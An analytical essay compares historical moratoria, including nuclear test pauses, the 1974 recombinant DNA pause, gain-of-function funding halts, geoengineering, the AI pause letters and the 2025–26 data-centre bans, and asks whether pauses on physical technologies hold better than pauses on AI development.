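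Export controls have affected Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rule. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind closed models on Raschka's index.

More efficient training explains some of this, but probably not all. At a sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of about 1.6 in three months. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would have to wait about 15 months for efficiency alone to close the gap. Chinese developers must also be concentrating their chips on a few important models, renting or smuggling more chips, learning from the outputs of American models, or finding better methods of their own, and probably several of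 these at once.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Comparing each country's best models may also miss much of the effect, because developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. A Chinese company might match an American model three months later but only have enough chips to run far fewer copies.

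## Do moratoria hold better on physical technologies?

Export controls hold back a rival while everyone else carries on. A moratorium is harder to sustain because its participants have to stop their own work and trust others to do the same. Trusting them should be easier if each side can see whether the other has stopped. Pauses on nuclear tests or large buildings should therefore hold better than pauses on software, which people can work on out of sight.

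We can test this by asking the same questions about each moratorium: who had to stop, whether outsiders could see a breach, who could punish one, how long the pause lasted and how it ended.

### Nuclear tests: three years, then thirty

On 31 March 1958, days after completing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year once test-ban talks began, which they did on 31 October. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, notes that there were "many hurried tests" before the talks. The United States alone set off 37 devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before they began.

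The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and American instruments detected both tests. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but he kept to the pause. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos ran secret experiments, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Officials did not count these as weapons tests, and Soviet instruments could not have detected them.

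At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By July 1961, Americans approved of testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union announced in August that it would resume testing, and carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first of these Soviet tests, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

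Everyone could see the Soviet tests, but the only penalty was that the United States would test too, and Soviet leaders were evidently willing to accept that. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. The Soviet Union stopped testing again in 1985, this time alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it resumed in February 1987 because the United States had not stopped.

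The next pauses lasted much longer. The Soviet Union stopped testing after 1990, Britain after 1991, the United States after 1992, and France and China after 1996. By the end of 2025, all five had gone at least 29 years without a confirmed nuclear explosion, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests had not come into force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

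Detection had improved by then. A network of about 300 stations now monitors for explosions, and it detected all six North Korean tests. But the five powers also had less to gain from testing. The Cold War was over, and the United States had data from more than a thousand tests to use in computer simulations. Even this pause has been under strain. The United States has accused Russia of secret tests too small to detect reliably. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing again, though his energy secretary then said this would not involve nuclear explosions.

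### The biologists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to another's, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

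The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that depended on the risk. The riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

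No breach of the pause is known, but one would have been very hard to detect, because someone could have done the forbidden experiments with a few test tubes in an ordinary laboratory. Violations of the later guidelines could also easily go unnoticed. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and most people did not find out until the journal *Science* reported it that September.

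Several things made the 1974 pause easier to keep. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and some of the field's leading scientists had written the letter calling for the pause. It was expected to last only months, and a meeting was already planned. Most academic biologists also do experiments to publish them, and publishing a result that broke the pause would have revealed the violation.

In 1974 the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret network that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Weapons scientists don't need to publish, so outsiders would probably not have known if Biopreparat's scientists had broken the pause. The pause held among the people who wanted it to, but we know little about whether others observed it.

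### Cutting off grants for virus research

In October 2014, a few months after the forgotten smallpox vials turned up near Washington, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a new system for reviewing such work.

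A funder can enforce a pause without tracking every sample, because a university that breaks the rules risks losing its grants. But the funder still has to decide which experiments the pause covers. In 2016 the NIH allowed work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, to continue after deciding that the funding pause did not cover it. The agency said in 2021 that the American grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report promptly that one modified virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The pause also did not apply to research funded by other governments or private donors.

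In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. They had 120 days to write it and missed the deadline. That July, the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The pause did stop work, but scientists and officials disagreed about whether it stopped the right projects.

### Geoengineering

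Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, such as by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In October 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every country but not the United States, called for a halt to any geoengineering that might harm biodiversity until there was enough scientific evidence to justify it and proper controls existed. They exempted small, controlled studies. ETC Group, which had failed to get a moratorium on nanomaterials eight years earlier, campaigned for the decision and celebrated it.

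The decision is not legally binding and carries no penalty. In July 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada to feed plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide. The public did not learn of it until October, although satellites had recorded a large plankton bloom. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico and then publicised the release himself.

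These projects were tiny compared with what cooling the planet would take. Nobody has tried that, but no government was ready to try it in 2010 either, so although the moratorium has lasted, we cannot tell how much it has prevented.

### Two appeals to AI developers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and said governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

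Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Outsiders could not check this, and no government sent inspectors, although a training run bigger than GPT-4's would have needed a site large enough to find. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about two months.

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed it, but no government has imposed the prohibition. Neither appeal got developers to stop in the first place, so we can't learn from them whether a pause on AI would last.

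### Three hundred pauses on data centres

American towns, counties and states have paused the building of new data centres, which AI needs. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned them for a year. By early November 2026 more than 300 local moratoria were in force in 45 states, according to Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*. Local governments passed 196 of these between June and August. The moratoria most commonly last a year, and at least 25 places have extended theirs.

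Residents of these communities complained mainly about electricity bills, water and other costs. Most of the communities were not trying to slow AI down. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed having an AI data centre built in their area. That November, voters approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would have encouraged them.

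State governments moved more slowly. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted fourteen state legislatures where members had introduced restrictions by July. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a moratorium in New York, the first state to impose one. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators elsewhere hesitant to follow.

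New York's order paused state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres that could use at least 50 megawatts, unless the application was already complete. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* points out that the order did not cover local permits. The order also exempted sites used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expected the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) found no fixed deadline in the order.

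The 50-megawatt limit makes sense for protecting a power grid, but it would be a very loose limit on AI. A 49-megawatt site could run about 49,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in two months. New York had also not attracted the biggest data centres before the order, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Developers had still asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres and other large users to its grid, though not every request leads to construction.

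Texas is a more important location for the industry. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid while officials audited up to 300 proposed projects, most of them data centres. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for new data centres.

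Two campaign groups then went through the regulator's records and found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). At least six were new permits for construction sites. After one of the groups complained publicly, the regulator said it had suspended those six (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Outsiders had detected this apparent breach from a government database, without having to look at a building. By 18 November the regulator was reviewing data-centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

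The data center moratoria seem to have halted very little construction. In October the research firm SemiAnalysis examined the projects one by one, leaving out the Texas permit pause. It expected delays to only three projects, totaling 2.3 of the about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the other moratoria did not cover the relevant site or permit, or came at the wrong time. Many places had no project to stop.

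The 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity is enough to power about 2.3 million H100s, but SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts of new data centres to come online in 2027. The moratoria on new construction also don't stop existing data centres from training models.

### The cases side by side

| Moratorium | Who had to stop | Could outsiders see a breach? | Penalty | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
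| Nuclear tests, 1958 | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Mostly | Others resume | 34 months | Soviet Union resumed |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union | Mostly | None | Almost 19 months | Soviet Union resumed |
| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Five nuclear powers | Yes, except very small tests | Others resume, political cost | 29 years or more by 2025 | Still in place at the end of 2025 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | Rarely, unless published | Loss of reputation | 7 months | Replaced by safety rules |
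| Virus research, 2014 | US-funded researchers | Rarely | Loss of grants | 38 months | Replaced by case reviews |
| Virus research, 2025 | US-funded researchers | Rarely | Loss of grants | Open-ended | Tied to a new policy, which missed its deadline |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Nearly all countries | Large projects, yes | None | Open-ended | No end date |
| AI letter, 2023 | AI laboratories | Large data centres, but not their work | None | Never began | Companies carried on |
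| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | AI developers | As above | None proposed | Never began | No prohibition followed |
| New York data centres, 2026 | Developers of large sites | Yes | No permit | About a year expected | Due to end after a study |
| Texas environmental permits, 2026 | Data-centre developers | Yes, in public records | No permit | About 2 months | Reviews resumed |
| Local data-centre moratoria, 2025–26 | Developers | Yes | No permit | Usually a year | Many expire by summer 2027 |

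The table offers little support for the idea that visible, physical activities are easier to pause. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments held even though a breach would have been hard to see. The 1958 pause on nuclear testing collapsed, although everyone could see that it had been broken. Nuclear explosions were just as physical in the 1990s as in 1961, but governments wanted them much less by then.

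The data-centre moratoria are the best evidence that moratoria hold better on physical technologies. A developer cannot secretly put up a 50-megawatt building in a town that has refused permission, and the building also needs a grid connection. But the virus-research pauses worked in a similar way without a visible object, because researchers needed the government's money. In both cases, an official can withhold something the developer or researcher needs.

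Twelve rows are too few for statistics, and they are not independent. The same few governments account for three of them, and the last row combines hundreds of local decisions that influenced each other. More fundamentally, the table contains no case in which several rivals paused a purely digital technology. The pauses called for in the two AI appeals never started, so they cannot show that such a pause would fail once it began. Pauses on physical technologies can also fail to start, as ETC Group found with nanomaterials and the Maine legislature with data centres.

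The closest digital examples are pauses that companies imposed on their own services or research, as OpenAI did in 2026. In June 2020 Amazon banned police from using its face-recognition service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. These pauses show that a company can stop itself, but they don't show that it would trust a competitor to do the same.

### Technologies that nobody built

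Formal moratoria are a small part of the history of technological restraint. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (Maas, 2022) includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started. Some cases are closer to software. The Soviet Union dropped OGAS, a plan for a national computer network, and in the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

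Maas argues that we underestimate how often restraint succeeds because we remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop better than the technologies that were never built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. If he is right, any table of famous moratoria, including the one above, leaves out many successes.

A technology can also be mistaken for a case of restraint when it was abandoned for other reasons. Maas lists electric cars, which lost ground to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, and emphasises that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered at least as much. He also lists Project West Ford, in which the United States put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Communications satellites soon made the needles unnecessary, so giving them up was not much of a test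 of restraint. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate and that many of his cases need more work.

AI Impacts, an American research group, has tried to address this problem by looking for technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but did not. Its co-founder, Katja Grace, lists several in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including human cloning, some genetic engineering and much medical research. One of her examples is a vaccine against group A strep, a bacterium that she says kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators blocked human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s until the 2000s.

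Vaccine trials are physical, but regulators did not rely on detecting secret ones, which would have been pointless because a company would eventually have needed their approval to sell the vaccine. Human cloning is also physical and could be done in a private clinic, but many scientists avoid it because they think it is wrong or fear for their careers. These examples suggest that valuable technologies can be restrained, but that restraint often depends more on licensing and professional disapproval than on detection.

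AI has weaker versions of both. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to profit, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI makes money at every stage and has many developers. Maas wrote this in 2022, before the public turned against data centres, but people mostly object to having them nearby.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Critics of moratoria argue that a pause only shifts the work to another place or another time. This happened in 1958, when the United States crowded nuclear tests into the weeks before the deadline. The American pause in funding for virus research left laboratories in other countries free to continue.

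Data centres can move too. Tilton (2026) found in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that most of the bans were in metropolitan areas while more new facilities were heading for rural ones. Depp (2026) complains in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that many people want America to win the AI race but want another town to host the machines. Moving the project may be all the town wants, but it makes the moratorium nearly useless to someone who wants to slow AI, because a chip trains a model just as well in the next county.

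Technology companies also warn that blocking data centres would let China take the lead. This objection is stronger against a pause on training, because the best Chinese models are only months behind. If only American companies stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese would probably move ahead. But Chinese developers might slow down, because some of their progress comes from learning from the outputs of American models, and there would be no new American models to learn from.

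A pause can also lose some of its effect later, even if every developer joins:

**net delay = length of the pause − time saved on the next training run**

Suppose a company was about to start a four-month training run when a six-month pause began. If it doubled its stock of chips during the pause, it could then finish the run in two months, so the model would arrive four months late instead of six. Stopping the company from adding chips would preserve the full six-month delay. Inspectors could check whether the company had added chips more easily than they could check what its researchers were working on.
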